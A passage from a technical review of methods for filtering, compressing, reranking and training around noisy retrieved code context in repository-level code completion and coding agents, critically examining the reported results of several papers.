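DeepSeek-Coder solved 58 tasks with no retrieved chunks, 72 with three and 55 with ten. Filtering the ten chunks with MRCoder raised the last figure to 84. The paper's headline gain of 52.7% is this rise, from 23.9% to 36.5% of tasks, so it compares the filter with ordinary retrieval at its worst setting. A developer could avoid much of that loss by retrieving fewer chunks. When each method uses its best number of chunks, MRCoder leads by 12 tasks with DeepSeek-Coder and 7 with Qwen2.5-Coder. On 1,462 tasks from the DevEval benchmark, the same comparison gives leads of 1.8 and 4.0 percentage points, respectively.

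These gains are somewhat larger than CodeFilter's with frozen generators, but the results don't show which filter is better. Wang and colleagues compared MRCoder with Repoformer but not with CodeFilter, and their tasks, chunks and metric all differ from those of Li and colleagues. Whole functions are also much longer than ten-line chunks, so the generator had far more text that could distract it. Ten functions came to about 7,300 tokens, which MRCoder roughly halved.

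The results for different numbers of chunks suggest a control that would strengthen the CodeFilter test, because CodeFilter both shortens the prompt and changes which chunks are in it. Giving the frozen generators the highest-ranked chunks, in the same number as CodeFilter keeps, would show how much CodeFilter's choice of chunks matters.

MRCoder can also miss misleading code. In the invoice example, it would keep both definitions of `format_price` if the draft called that function. It would probably drop the retry file, but that was the least dangerous of the three wrong candidates.

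### Whether stronger models need the filter less

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score with all ten chunks and gained the least from CodeFilter, about two tasks in infilling and one in left-to-right generation. Its edit similarity fell by more than half a point in both settings. This may mean that a strong model can ignore bad chunks without help. The experiment by Elkoussy and Perez supports this reading, since irrelevant chunks lowered the score of their 70-billion-parameter model by only 0.04 points and the scores of their two 4-billion-parameter models by roughly a point or more each. They conclude that tolerance of noise grows with model size and also depends on a model's design, though three models from three families are weak evidence for a trend.

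The other generators in the CodeFilter test also show no clear relationship between a generator's strength and its gain from filtering. In left-to-right completion, CodeLlama-13B and Qwen2.5-Coder had almost the same score when given all the chunks, yet one gained 1.18 points from filtering and the other 0.07. The scores also may not measure strength well. GPT-3.5-turbo scored lowest, perhaps because a chat model often writes correct code in a different form from the original.

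R1's small gain could also come from a mismatch between the filter and the generator. CodeFilter-3B learned which chunks help a small StarCoder model. R1 may be unaffected by some chunks that make StarCoder less accurate, and may benefit from some that StarCoder cannot use. The filter would then remove some chunks that hurt R1 and some that help it, and the effects would roughly cancel.

Huo and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that better models can still benefit from filtering. They tested several frozen models with their own filter, which chooses chunks as a set, on the same RepoEval function calls in the infilling setting. The exact-match rate rose by 4.25 points for GPT-5, 4.18 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 7.35 for DeepSeek-R1. The two strongest models gained less than R1, which fits the idea that stronger models need filtering less, but they still gained about four points, more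 than almost any model gained from CodeFilter.

The two results for R1 are hard to reconcile. On the same benchmark, R1 gained 0.15 points from one filter and 7.35 from the other, and its score with all ten chunks was 54.88% in one paper and 51.61% in the other. Either the filters differ greatly in quality, or differences in set-up affect the results more than the model's strength does. Running both filters on identical prompts for R1 would show which explanation is right.

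A filter can be worth using even if it doesn't improve accuracy. With R1, CodeFilter removed most of the retrieved text without changing the exact-match score. When a small model filters the text and a large model writes the code, the large model, whose tokens usually cost more, has much less to read.

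## Tests of a filter that judges chunks as a set

CodeFilter is trained on labels that rate each chunk as if it were the only one in the prompt. Huo and colleagues built RepoShapley to correct this. It is trained on labels derived from whole sets of chunks, and it processes all ten retrieved chunks before selecting which to keep. RepoShapley beat CodeFilter in every published comparison, but the Shapley values it is named after appear to have no effect on the labels.

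### From single scores to keep-or-drop labels

Huo and colleagues took 50,000 gaps from 7,500 Python repositories and retrieved ten chunks for each. In half of the cases the query included the missing code. They then labelled the chunks in five steps:

1. They scored each chunk alone. The score s(c) is the change in the log-likelihood of the correct code, per token, when the prompt gains that chunk.
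2. They used a simple formula to estimate the value of any set S. It adds up the scores and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve: v̂(S) = σ(β × Σ s(c)) − ½, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The curve flattens at both ends, so one more helpful chunk adds little to a set that already has several. The constant β, which controls how soon the curve flattens, was 1.
3. They computed each chunk's Shapley value, its average contribution over all orders of arrival, from this formula. Evaluating all 1,024 sets this way is fast because the language model does not have to run.
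4. They tried a shortlist of sets on the real generator and kept the set whose output was closest to the correct code. The shortlist contained the top chunk, the top two, the top three and so on, ranked by Shapley value. It also contained short lists ranked by single-chunk score, and pairs and triples of the three chunks with the best single-chunk scores.
5. They labelled the chunks in the winning set "keep" and the others "drop". If the winning set did no better than the open file alone, they labelled the task as one that needs no retrieval.

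One model then learned from these labels both to choose chunks and to write the missing code from the chosen ones. When it completes code, it first decides whether to retrieve. If it does, it reads all ten chunks, decides one by one which to keep, and writes the code from those.

Reading everything first could help with the invoice example, because RepoShapley has both definitions of `format_price` in view before it decides about either.

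### Accuracy, speed and other languages

The main tests used three sizes of StarCoderBase and two of CodeLlama. The table shows results on RepoEval, scored by exact match for lines and function calls and by unit tests for function bodies. The figures are averages over the five models, except in the first column of results.

| Method | Lines, 1B model | Lines | Function calls | Function bodies | Function bodies, left-to-right |
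|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 43.14% | 49.7% | 41.2% | 24.7% | 21.0% |
| All ten chunks | 52.27% | 58.0% | 48.4% | 30.0% | 26.3% |
| Repoformer | 54.71% | 59.2% | 49.3% | 32.9% | 27.3% |
| CodeFilter | 57.19% | 61.6% | 51.9% | 34.5% | 28.2% |
| RepoShapley | 61.34% | 65.9% | 56.7% | 39.1% | 33.9% |

(All columns except the last are for infilling.)

With the 1B model, RepoShapley completed about 66 more of the 1,600 lines than CodeFilter did. It scored higher in all 110 comparisons across three benchmarks, five models and both settings, by 3.6 to 5.6 points in infilling and 5.2 to 6.7 points in left-to-right completion.

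The average lead over CodeFilter was similar on function bodies (4.6 points), lines (4.3) and function calls (4.8), although Huo and colleagues say that their method helps most on difficult tasks. If the gains came from choosing better combinations of chunks, the lead should be noticeably larger on function bodies than on lines, because a whole function usually draws on more pieces of a repository. The larger lead in left-to-right completion is also unexpected, since the model then has less information about what the missing code should do.

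The filter's extra accuracy takes more time. With the 1B model, a request took 1,053 milliseconds, about 11% longer than with CodeFilter and 59% longer than with Repoformer. The time rose to 3.5 seconds with 13 candidate chunks and 18.8 seconds with 20. Huo and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of possible sets, but the trained model never goes through the sets when it completes code, so the cause is unclear. Longer lists did little to improve accuracy. With 20 chunks, exact match on lines was 61.76%, and edit similarity was almost three points lower than with ten.

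The method also works in other languages, provided the training data includes them. Huo and colleagues labelled tasks in Java, C# and TypeScript as well as Python and trained one model on the mixture. On CrossCodeEval, its edit similarity was 7 to 10 points higher than that of an untrained model given every chunk. They ran neither CodeFilter nor a trained model without filtering on these languages, so the gain combines the effects of training and filtering.

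### What the formula cannot detect

The formula calculates a set's value only from the sum of the single-chunk scores, so it cannot represent an interaction between two particular chunks. For the same reason, the Shapley values have the same signs and order as those scores.

A chunk's Shapley value always has the same sign as its score. Adding a chunk with a positive score to any set raises the sum, and because the curve always rises, it also raises the set's value. The chunk's contribution is therefore positive in every order of arrival, and so is the average of those contributions, which is its Shapley value. The same reasoning applies to negative and zero scores.

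Suppose chunk A has a higher score than chunk B. Swapping A and B in any order of arrival gives a second order. Let C be the set of chunks, other than B, that arrive before A in the first order.

- If A came before B in the first order, A contributes v̂(C and A) − v̂(C). In the swapped order, B contributes v̂(C and B) − v̂(C). A's contribution is larger, because adding A gives a higher sum than adding B.
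- If A came after B in the first order, A contributes v̂(C, A and B) − v̂(C and B). In the swapped order, B contributes v̂(C, A and B) − v̂(C and A). A's contribution is again larger, because it subtracts the smaller value.

Swapping A and B pairs each order with exactly one other. A's contribution in an order always exceeds B's contribution in the paired order, so A's average contribution is higher. Chunks with equal scores have equal Shapley values.

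This is a case of a general result in game theory. In *Desirability and social rankings*, Aleandri, Fritz and Moretti (2024) call one player strictly more desirable than another if replacing the second with the first raises the value of some groups and lowers none. *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing* (2025) lists agreement with this ranking as a known property of the Shapley value. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) uses the same replacement to prove a strict version of this property for a related measure.

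Two of the invented pairs from earlier show what the formula misses. The table gives the value of A alone, B alone and both together, then the Shapley values of A and B.

| Pair | Real values | Formula's values | Real Shapley values | Formula's Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface and implementation | 0, 0, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0 |
| Current and old definition | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.12, 0.07, 0.19 | 0.15, −0.05 | 0.12, 0.07 |

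The interface and its implementation help only when both are present, but the formula gives them no value. It also rates the two conflicting definitions of `format_price` together above the current definition alone. Because it adds up the chunks' individual scores, it cannot distinguish two copies of one chunk from two different chunks with the same scores.

Huo and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may miss chunks that are weak alone but useful together. The proof is stronger because it covers every interaction, including conflicts between two chunks.

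The published algorithm uses only the order of the Shapley values, not their sizes. It sorts the chunks once by Shapley value and once by single-chunk score, then builds the shortlist from the two sorted lists. Without ties, these lists are identical, so deleting the Shapley calculation would not change any label.

RepoShapley can therefore learn about interactions only by testing sets of chunks on the generator. This step can handle the old definition, because the shortlist includes the top-ranked chunk alone. It is less suited to an interface and implementation that each score zero. If they rank fifth and sixth, every shortlisted set that contains both also contains the four chunks ranked above them.

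### Where the accuracy comes from

Huo and colleagues retrained the 1B model with parts of the method removed or changed. The table gives exact matches in infilling.

| Version | Lines | Function calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 61.34% | 53.62% |
| No trials of sets on the generator | 38.50% | 36.15% |
| Labels from single-chunk scores | 58.45% | 48.46% |
| Plain sum instead of the S-shaped curve | 59.92% | 50.73% |
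| Same weight for every chunk | 60.18% | 51.82% |
| Trained only to write code | 59.88% | 52.12% |
| No decision about whether to retrieve | 61.26% | 52.15% |

Without trials of chunk sets on the generator, accuracy fell below that of an untrained model with no retrieval. The trials therefore seem essential, but poor labels alone are unlikely to explain so large a fall. By the proof above, keeping chunks with positive Shapley values means keeping chunks with positive single-chunk scores, and Li and colleagues found that selecting chunks by such scores made completions more accurate. The trials also determine which tasks need retrieval and which to leave out of training, so removing the trials may have disrupted several parts of the training at once.

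The smaller differences are hard to interpret. With a plain sum, each chunk's Shapley value equals its single-chunk score, so the ranking and the labels should be the same as in the full method. Yet exact match on lines fell by 1.4 points and edit similarity by 6.4. Changing β should not affect the ranking either, but edit similarity was 82.8 when β was 1, 78.5 when it was 0.1 and 80.4 when it was 5.

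Another test replaced the Shapley ranking with the single-chunk ranking and kept the trials. Edit similarity fell from 82.78 to 74.21, although the two rankings should match. Either results vary greatly between training runs, or the experiments used a different procedure from the published one.

The shortlist is another reason to suspect a difference. Ten ranked lists, plus the pairs and triples of the top three chunks, make only 12 different sets, but Huo and colleagues report an average of 18. They also varied how many top chunks supplied the pairs and triples. Exact match on lines was 45.15% with none, 57.73% with one, 59.15% with two and 61.34% with three. The first two increases should not have happened, because one chunk cannot form a pair and the only pair from two chunks is already on the shortlist as the top two.

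With this model, RepoShapley led CodeFilter by 3.9 points in edit similarity on lines, which is less than some of these unexplained differences. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a lead in all 110 comparisons, so RepoShapley is probably the more accurate system. But the experiments do not establish that judging chunks as a set is the reason.

Training is a strong alternative explanation for most of the gain. The version trained only to write code never learned to choose chunks. It presumably received all ten, since Huo and colleagues attribute its lower score to leftover noise. It still reached 59.88% on lines, compared with 52.27% for the untrained model with the same chunks. If it did receive all ten, training accounted for 7.6 points of the 9.1-point gain and filtering the prompt for 1.5. On function calls, the split would be 7.9 and 1.5.

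The same version also beat CodeFilter by 2.7 points on lines and 3.8 on function calls. RepoShapley therefore had about two-thirds of its lead before it filtered anything. The trials may still have contributed to that part of the lead, because they selected the context in RepoShapley's training examples.

Deciding whether to retrieve added almost nothing to accuracy in completing lines, as with Repoformer, but it cut the time per request from 1,462 milliseconds to 1,053. Labelling takes far longer, at 348 seconds per task, so labelling 50,000 tasks one after another would take about 200 days.

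### Frozen newer models

Huo and colleagues also used RepoShapley to choose chunks for five frozen models from 2025. The gains on function calls in the previous section come from this test, and the table gives exact matches on single lines.

| Generator | All ten chunks | RepoShapley's choice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.94% | 68.79% | +5.85 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 63.38% | 69.51% | +6.13 |
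| GLM-4.5 | 65.93% | 69.96% | +4.03 |
| GPT-5 | 66.51% | 70.37% | +3.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68.23% | 71.09% | +2.86 |

Models that did better with all ten chunks generally gained less from the filter, but Claude Opus 4.1 still completed about 46 more of the 1,600 lines with it.

These gains are two to four times the 1.5 points that filtering seemed to add for the trained 1B model. Both results could be right if training had already made the small model less sensitive to bad chunks. Measuring how much of the gain came from undoing harm would require a run with no retrieved text, which these tests lacked. Some of the gain could also come from shorter prompts, as in the CodeFilter test.

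### What filtering loses

A filter that keeps little may throw away code the generator needs. Of the three trained systems, Repoformer kept the most retrieved text, followed by RepoShapley and then CodeFilter. The exact amounts are doubtful, because Huo and colleagues report more than 12,000 retrieved tokens for Repoformer on function bodies, but ten chunks at their stated size of 512 tokens total only 5,120.

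On RepoEval's single-line tasks, which are simple, RepoShapley kept about 90% of the chunks that the retriever had scored highly. Its choices differed from the retriever's more often on function calls, where 24% of the chunks it kept had low retrieval scores. Huo and colleagues argue that CodeFilter removes too many chunks, including some that are weak alone but necessary in combination.

RepoShapley's higher accuracy fits that argument, but a test of the dropped chunks does not clearly support it. With only RepoShapley's dropped chunks in the prompt, exact match was 34.72%, slightly higher than with only CodeFilter's. If CodeFilter were dropping much more useful code, its dropped chunks should have scored higher. However, the test separates dropped chunks from kept ones, so it could miss chunks that help only in combination with the kept ones. A better test would add CodeFilter's dropped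 chunks back to its prompts one at a time and count the completions that become correct.

Weak but necessary chunks seem rare in short completions, since Li and colleagues removed the neutral chunks with almost no loss of accuracy. Such chunks may be more common when the missing code is a whole function.

The RepoShapley paper includes a worked example that is meant to show three chunks that belong together. The missing code records the end of a logged event by calling `add_event_end`, a method defined in the open file. RepoShapley kept three chunks about timestamps and wrote the call correctly. Given all ten chunks, the model wrote a loop that tries several date formats. Huo and colleagues blame unrelated chunks, such as one about formatting messages. But the faulty loop uses a list called `ts_formats`, which appears in two of the chunks that RepoShapley kept. The model may not have needed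 any of the three, and a run without retrieval would have shown whether it did.

Research on pruning for coding agents gives clearer evidence that relevance alone is too narrow a test. *Context Pruning for Coding Agents via Multi-Rubric Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes LaMR, which selects individual lines of code. A version trained only on direct relevance missed some of the lines that the relevant ones depend on, and adding labels for dependencies improved the balance between keeping useful lines and dropping useless ones. Heavier pruning also made some versions less reliable. One version was competitive at fourfold compression, where it answered 60.36% of questions about long code correctly, but it answered only 51.82% correctly at eightfold. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) reports a similar problem with coarse retrieval, which lowered an agent's success rate to 50%, probably because it missed implementation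 details.

RepoShapley's training data has a gap that could make such losses worse. Huo and colleagues discarded every task on which even the winning set gave an edit similarity below 50. This keeps unreliable labels out of the training, but it also leaves few examples of searches that return nothing good enough, which the model will still have to handle in use. One failure that Huo and colleagues describe is that when all ten chunks are poor, the model may keep some of them instead of relying on the open file.

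## Tests of compression, reranking and noise-tolerant training

When a filter drops a useful chunk by mistake, the generator loses everything in it. Researchers have also tried to limit the harm from retrieved text without rejecting whole chunks, by compressing them, cutting out function bodies, reordering and merging search results, and training generators to tolerate noise.

### Compressing chunks into vectors

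A language model turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. A system can therefore skip the text and give the model vectors directly. Sorokin, Sedykh and Malykh (2026), in *Hierarchical Embedding Fusion for Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, built such a system, called HEF. It works in two stages:

1. In advance, HEF splits the repository into chunks of up to 512 tokens and turns each chunk into one vector. A small language model then merges up to eight vectors at a time, until there is one for each file, each directory and the whole repository.
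2. For each completion, HEF finds the 32 vectors closest to the code before the gap, from any level. A small network converts them into a form the generator can read, and they replace thousands of tokens of retrieved code.

Sorokin and colleagues tested HEF on tasks where every retrieved chunk was predicted to make the correct code less likely. They scored the output from 0 to 100 with CodeBLEU. This metric averages four kinds of similarity to the reference code: shared word sequences, shared sequences with extra weight on keywords, matching syntax, and matching data flow between variables. Like edit similarity, CodeBLEU does not test whether the code works.

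| Model and context | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, no retrieved text | 18.10 |
| Same model, 4,000 tokens of retrieved text | 14.40 |
| HEF | 16.70 |

The raw text lowered the score by 3.7 points. HEF recovered 2.3 of those points but still did worse than no retrieval.

Even this partial recovery may be overstated, because HEF's generator had extra training and the model in the other two rows did not. In a separate test, training HEF with randomly chosen context raised CodeBLEU by 1.2 points. If training alone adds about as much here, the compressed context lowered CodeBLEU by roughly 2.6 points instead of 1.4.

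HEF also uses filtering, but during training. Sorokin and colleagues kept only contexts that made the correct code at least 1.22 times as likely. On their validation tasks, HEF scored 36.20 after training on these contexts and 24.53 after training on random ones.

The generator also could not recover exact, rare names from the vectors, so many of HEF's errors were invented identifiers. Adding up to 64 tokens that listed the project's own names raised CodeBLEU from 38.35 to 42.80. In the invoice example, a vector might convey that a chunk formats prices but not that it takes a `currency` argument. The old and current definitions of `format_price` would probably have very similar vectors, so compression would do little to distinguish them.

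In *CoRoVA*, Cherniuk, Sushko and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled test with a frozen generator, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They turned each of ten retrieved chunks into one vector and trained only the network that converts the vectors. The table gives exact matches.

| Benchmark | No retrieval | Retrieved text | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepoEval, Python | 58.13% | 64.56% | 60.56% |
| RepoEval function calls, Python | 48.75% | 55.00% | 51.31% |
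| CrossCodeLongEval, Python | 45.64% | 49.74% | 47.16% |
| Updated RepoEval, Java | 52.71% | 55.63% | 54.11% |
| The Stack v2, Java | 68.30% | 70.92% | 71.20% |

On the first four benchmarks, compression kept only 37–48% of the gain from retrieval. It kept the whole gain on the fifth, but those tasks came from the same collection as the training data.

Completions that were right without retrieval stayed right only slightly more often with compressed context than with raw context. Compression did somewhat better in unit tests on 244 functions from three repositories. Raw context lowered pass@5 in two of the repositories compared with no retrieval. Compressed context beat raw context in all three, but in one it still scored 52.76%, below the 56.11% without retrieval. Compression most clearly improved speed, cutting the wait for the first token by 20–38%.

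In *On the Effectiveness of Context Compression for Repository-Level Tasks*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much better results for compressing context into vectors. On 100 Python completions, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got 27 exactly right without repository context, 33 with the full context and 40 to 44 with four kinds of vector compression. On 100 Java completions, the corresponding figures were 28, 34 and 27 to 35. Feng and colleagues conclude that the vectors filter out noise.

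Training could also explain the gain, because the compressors were trained on more than 10,000 tasks from the same benchmark. With a smaller model, accuracy hardly changed between fourfold and 128-fold compression, but the edit similarity between the original source files and files rebuilt from the vectors fell from 92% to 41%. If accuracy does not depend on how much code the vectors preserve, much of the gain may come from training on similar tasks. Giving the trained compressor code from an unrelated repository would test this.

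### Keeping function headers and dropping bodies

A function's header gives its name and arguments, and its body contains the code it runs. In *Hierarchical Context Pruning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested which of these a model needs from other files. They gave six models code from the whole repository, removed different parts of it, and measured exact matches on 2,655 Python tasks from CrossCodeEval. The table shows four of the models.

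| Code from other files | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | StarCoder2-7B | CodeGemma-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.14% | 22.98% | 30.58% | 16.72% |
| Everything | 33.94% | 31.45% | 36.69% | 6.18% |
| Functions and classes only | 36.20% | 34.43% | 39.55% | 6.55% |
| The same, without function bodies | 34.73% | 31.26% | 38.31% | 9.83% |
| Bodies restored in directly imported files | 36.87% | 32.62% | 39.17% | 9.45% |
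| Bodies of the five most similar functions also restored | 39.74% | 35.76% | 42.44% | 9.64% |

For the three larger models, removing every function body lowered scores by 1.2 to 3.2 points, but the models still did about as well as when everything was included. Most of the useful information is therefore in names and arguments. In the invoice example, the header `def format_price(amount, currency):` contains everything the missing line needs from the other file.

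The test probably understates the value of bodies. A full repository averaged about 50,000 tokens, far more than these models could read, so the longer prompts were truncated. Removing bodies made room for more headers, which may have hidden some of the harm from removing them.

Restoring the bodies of just five similar functions added about three points, so some function bodies clearly matter. Gu and colleagues found that similar code caused losses when models wrote whole functions, whereas in these tasks models only complete a line.

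The full method, HCP, also drops the less relevant headers, cutting the prompt to about 8,000 tokens. With HCP, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B reached 12.88%, recovering nearly two-thirds of what it had lost when given the whole repository. It still did worse than with no added context, as HEF did on its hardest tasks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this model had not learned to handle prompts containing several files.

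Pruning without regard to code structure works less well. Feng and colleagues tested three tools from the LLMLingua family, which were designed for ordinary prose and delete the tokens they score as least informative. On 100 Python completions, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B got 28 right without repository context, 34 with all of it, and only 26 or 27 after the tools had cut it to about a quarter. Feng and colleagues explain that the tools delete imports, headers and indentation early because these are easy to predict. The tools therefore tend to remove the parts that HCP keeps.

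Keeping headers does not protect against stale code. The header was the outdated part in all 17 changes that Weng and colleagues studied. HCP would shorten the old definition of `format_price` to `def format_price(amount):`, keeping the part that misleads the model.

### Reordering and merging search results

Reranking reorders the retrieved results, which determines which ones fit in the prompt. The first few matter most. *Enhancing Knowledge Density via Hierarchical Context Pruning for Retrieval-Augmented Repository-Level Code Completion* (2025) reports that accuracy stopped rising after three or four retrieved examples. *CodeRAG* (2025) reranks results by prompting a language model to pick the snippet that would help most.

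*Better Call Grep* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes GrepRAG, a method that needs less computation. A language model reads the unfinished code and writes about ten keyword searches, usually for the names of classes, methods or variables. A fast text-search tool then runs them across the repository.

The first version ranked the matches by Jaccard similarity. Wang and colleagues examined 643 tasks that this version failed and a rival system solved. In more than 70% of them, its searches had found the code that the rival used. Common words such as `init` and `config` pushed irrelevant matches up the list, and overlapping matches filled the prompt with repeated lines.

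The revised system used BM25 instead of Jaccard similarity, so that rare names counted for more, and merged matches that overlapped or sat next to each other in a file. The table gives exact matches on CrossCodeEval with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the frozen generator.

| Method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 15.57% | 22.49% |
| Ordinary BM25 retrieval | 24.99% | 29.64% |
| Keyword searches, first version | 38.61% | 41.70% |
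| With reranking only | 39.12% | 42.17% |
| With merging only | 41.93% | 42.87% |
| With both | 42.29% | 43.15% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary retrieval came from searching for the right names. On the 2,665 Python tasks, reranking alone added about 14 correct answers and merging alone added about 88. Merging removes repetition, not misleading code, so its benefit may come from making room for other, useful code.

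Harm from retrieval is easier to see on a set of Java function calls from an updated version of RepoEval, where more completions are correct without retrieval. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp completed 35.22% of them correctly without retrieval, 31.82% with ordinary BM25 retrieval and 45.67% with GrepRAG. Ordinary retrieval therefore lowered accuracy, while GrepRAG raised it by about ten points. GrepRAG would not necessarily help with stale code, because a search for `format_price` matches both the old and current definitions if the repository contains both.

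### Training the generator to cope with noise

The remaining approach trains the model that reads the retrieved text and leaves the text itself unchanged. In *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*, Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with IntentCoder, using 32,000 Python and Java tasks whose prompts contained both relevant and irrelevant code from other files.

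For each task, the model briefly reasons about what the programmer intends and then writes the next line. It does this six times, and each answer earns a reward. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The main part of the reward is:

reward = edit similarity × (1 + identifier score)

The identifier score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the names in the answer match those in the reference code. In the invoice example, the correct call gets a reward of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. The outdated call `format_price(total)` has an edit similarity of 0.54 and uses two of the four correct names, so its identifier score is 0.67 and its reward is 0.54 × (1 + 0.67) = 0.90. Smaller bonuses encourage the right format and a single line of code.

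Dai and colleagues also counted how many correct completions the added context broke. The table starts with the tasks that each untrained model solved using only the open file, out of 3,000 per language. (It omits Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on Python, where the published totals conflict.)

| Model and language | Solved without cross-file context | Broken, untrained | Newly solved, untrained | Broken, IntentCoder | Newly solved, IntentCoder |
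|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Java | 631 | 128 | 301 | 58 | 701 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Java | 686 | 131 | 351 | 83 | 645 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Python | 390 | 130 | 189 | 41 | 709 |

Cross-file context broke 19–33% of the completions that the untrained models had got right. With IntentCoder, the share fell to 9–12%.

The fall does not prove that IntentCoder resists bad context. Judging by the published totals, the trained models' results were also compared with the untrained models' answers, so the counts combine the effects of context and training. Some of the rescued tasks may have become easier because the model was better trained, much as most of Repoformer's accuracy gain came from training. Running IntentCoder without cross-file context would separate the two effects.

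### A sturdier generator or a better retriever

Dai and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with two retrievers on 2,139 Java tasks from CrossCodeEval, which allows a direct comparison between improving the generator and improving the search. The table gives exact matches.

| Generator | BM25 | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.33% | 15.71% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.87% | 20.35% |
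| IntentCoder | 15.33% | 26.79% |

IntentCoder's training alone raised the score of the untrained model with BM25 by 5.0 points, and the better retriever alone raised it by 5.4. Together they raised it by 16.5 points, considerably more than the 10.4-point sum of the separate gains.

Training added 11.1 points with the better retriever, more than twice the gain with BM25. IntentCoder seems to have become better at using relevant code. If it had mainly learned to ignore noise, training should have helped more with BM25, which returned more noise. However, a model cannot use a definition that the search missed, which limits what any training can achieve with a weak retriever.

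The gap between retrievers may also be unusually large here, since it was under one point in Ding and colleagues' Python tests.

GrepRAG's results on the Java part of CrossCodeEval suggest that better retrieval can improve accuracy even more than training the generator. Replacing BM25 with GrepRAG raised exact matches by 13.5 points for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 15.1 for Qwen3-Coder-Plus, with no training of either model. Both models are much stronger than the one Dai and colleagues trained, so the gains are not strictly comparable. But a better retriever can also work with models whose weights are private, while IntentCoder's training has to be repeated for each new generator.

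## Trials with coding agents

A completion tool writes its code once, and any mistake stays until a programmer notices it. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop. At each step it runs a search, opens a file, edits code or runs a test, then uses the result to decide what to do next. Suppose an agent finds the old definition of `format_price` and writes `format_price(total)`. When it runs the tests, Python reports that the argument `currency` is missing. The agent can then open the current file and fix the call, so the old definition adds a few steps but doesn't change the final code.

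Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval*, describe failing tests and error traces as signals that let agents abandon a wrong path. They also describe how an early mistake can commit an agent to a bad plan that later steps build on. In one of their examples, a search ranks `src/legacy/parser.py` above `src/core/parser.py`, the agent repairs the wrong file, and the tests still fail.

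### Outdated instructions that cost steps

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, measured this kind of recovery with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Many repositories contain an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent software loads at the start of every session. Mehtiyev and colleagues found three real files, each with an outdated line: a test command, the location of a file, and the steps for adding a component. They planted small bugs in the three projects and had the agents fix them with the line left stale, corrected or removed, across 732 runs.

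| Outdated line | Runs that used the old path | Fixed, line stale | Fixed, corrected | Fixed, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 77 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 84 of 84 |

The agents used an outdated line only when the task led them to it. Every fix ended with running the tests, so the agents used the old test command in nearly every trial. No task required the file whose listed location was wrong, and no agent looked for it there.

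In 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, the agent later reached the right one, typically within two tool calls. Sonnet made 7.8 calls per task with the stale test command, compared with 5.8 when the command was correct. It also made 7.8 calls when the command was removed. The evidence for these extra calls is weaker than the evidence for recovery, because the increase was clear only for Sonnet with the test command and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

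The agents also had a problem during recovery that the success rates don't show. The old test folder no longer existed, so the stale command ran no tests and ended with an error. But the agents had passed its output through `tail`, which shows only the last lines, and the system recorded that `tail` had succeeded instead of that the test command had failed. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the finished fix ran no tests. Sonnet eventually ran real tests in all 40, but an agent that trusted the first result would have submitted untested code.

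No agent corrected an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so later sessions would face the same problem. Outdated lines in these files may be common. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite a survey by Treude and Baltes that flagged possibly outdated code references in the instruction files of 23% of 356 repositories.

The planted bugs were easy, so the agents had plenty of time and budget to recover. Two wasted calls could matter more on a task that already takes an agent to its time or spending limit.

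### Mistakes that no test exposes

Using an old path produces an error that can reveal the mistake, but following a wrong coding convention produces no error. Mehtiyev and colleagues describe an experiment by Xu and Wu with 40 Python projects whose instruction files prescribed conventions that the existing code did not follow. Claude Code and Codex CLI, two widely used agents, followed the file in 90.1% of the scored choices. Adding one sentence that told them to prioritize the existing code reversed this.

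The same paper describes a second experiment, by Mohammadi and colleagues, in which agents chose between two implementations. They chose the better one every time when the written standard recommended it, 33% of the time when there was no standard, and never when the standard recommended the worse one. The misleading standard led to worse choices than having no standard, even though the agents could read the whole project.

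Running tests therefore does not protect an agent from mistakes like these, or from insecure code that passes its tests. Other checks can protect against some of these problems. The project described in *Codified Context*, where outdated documents had misled agents, uses a script that adds a warning at the start of a session if code has recently changed but the document describing it has not.

### Accurate instructions that agents do not need

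Instruction files can also be used to test how unneeded context affects an agent. The software supplies the whole file for every task, with no query or ranking, so trials with these files cannot measure how well a retriever or filter works. They can still show what happens when an agent reads accurate text about the right project that it does not need.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on two sets of tasks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 real issues from 11 popular Python projects, and an agent succeeds if its changes pass the project's tests. These projects had no instruction files, so each agent generated its own. CTXBENCH is a new set of 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written instruction files. The table gives success rates.

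| Model | SWE-bench Lite, no file | Generated file | CTXBENCH, no file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
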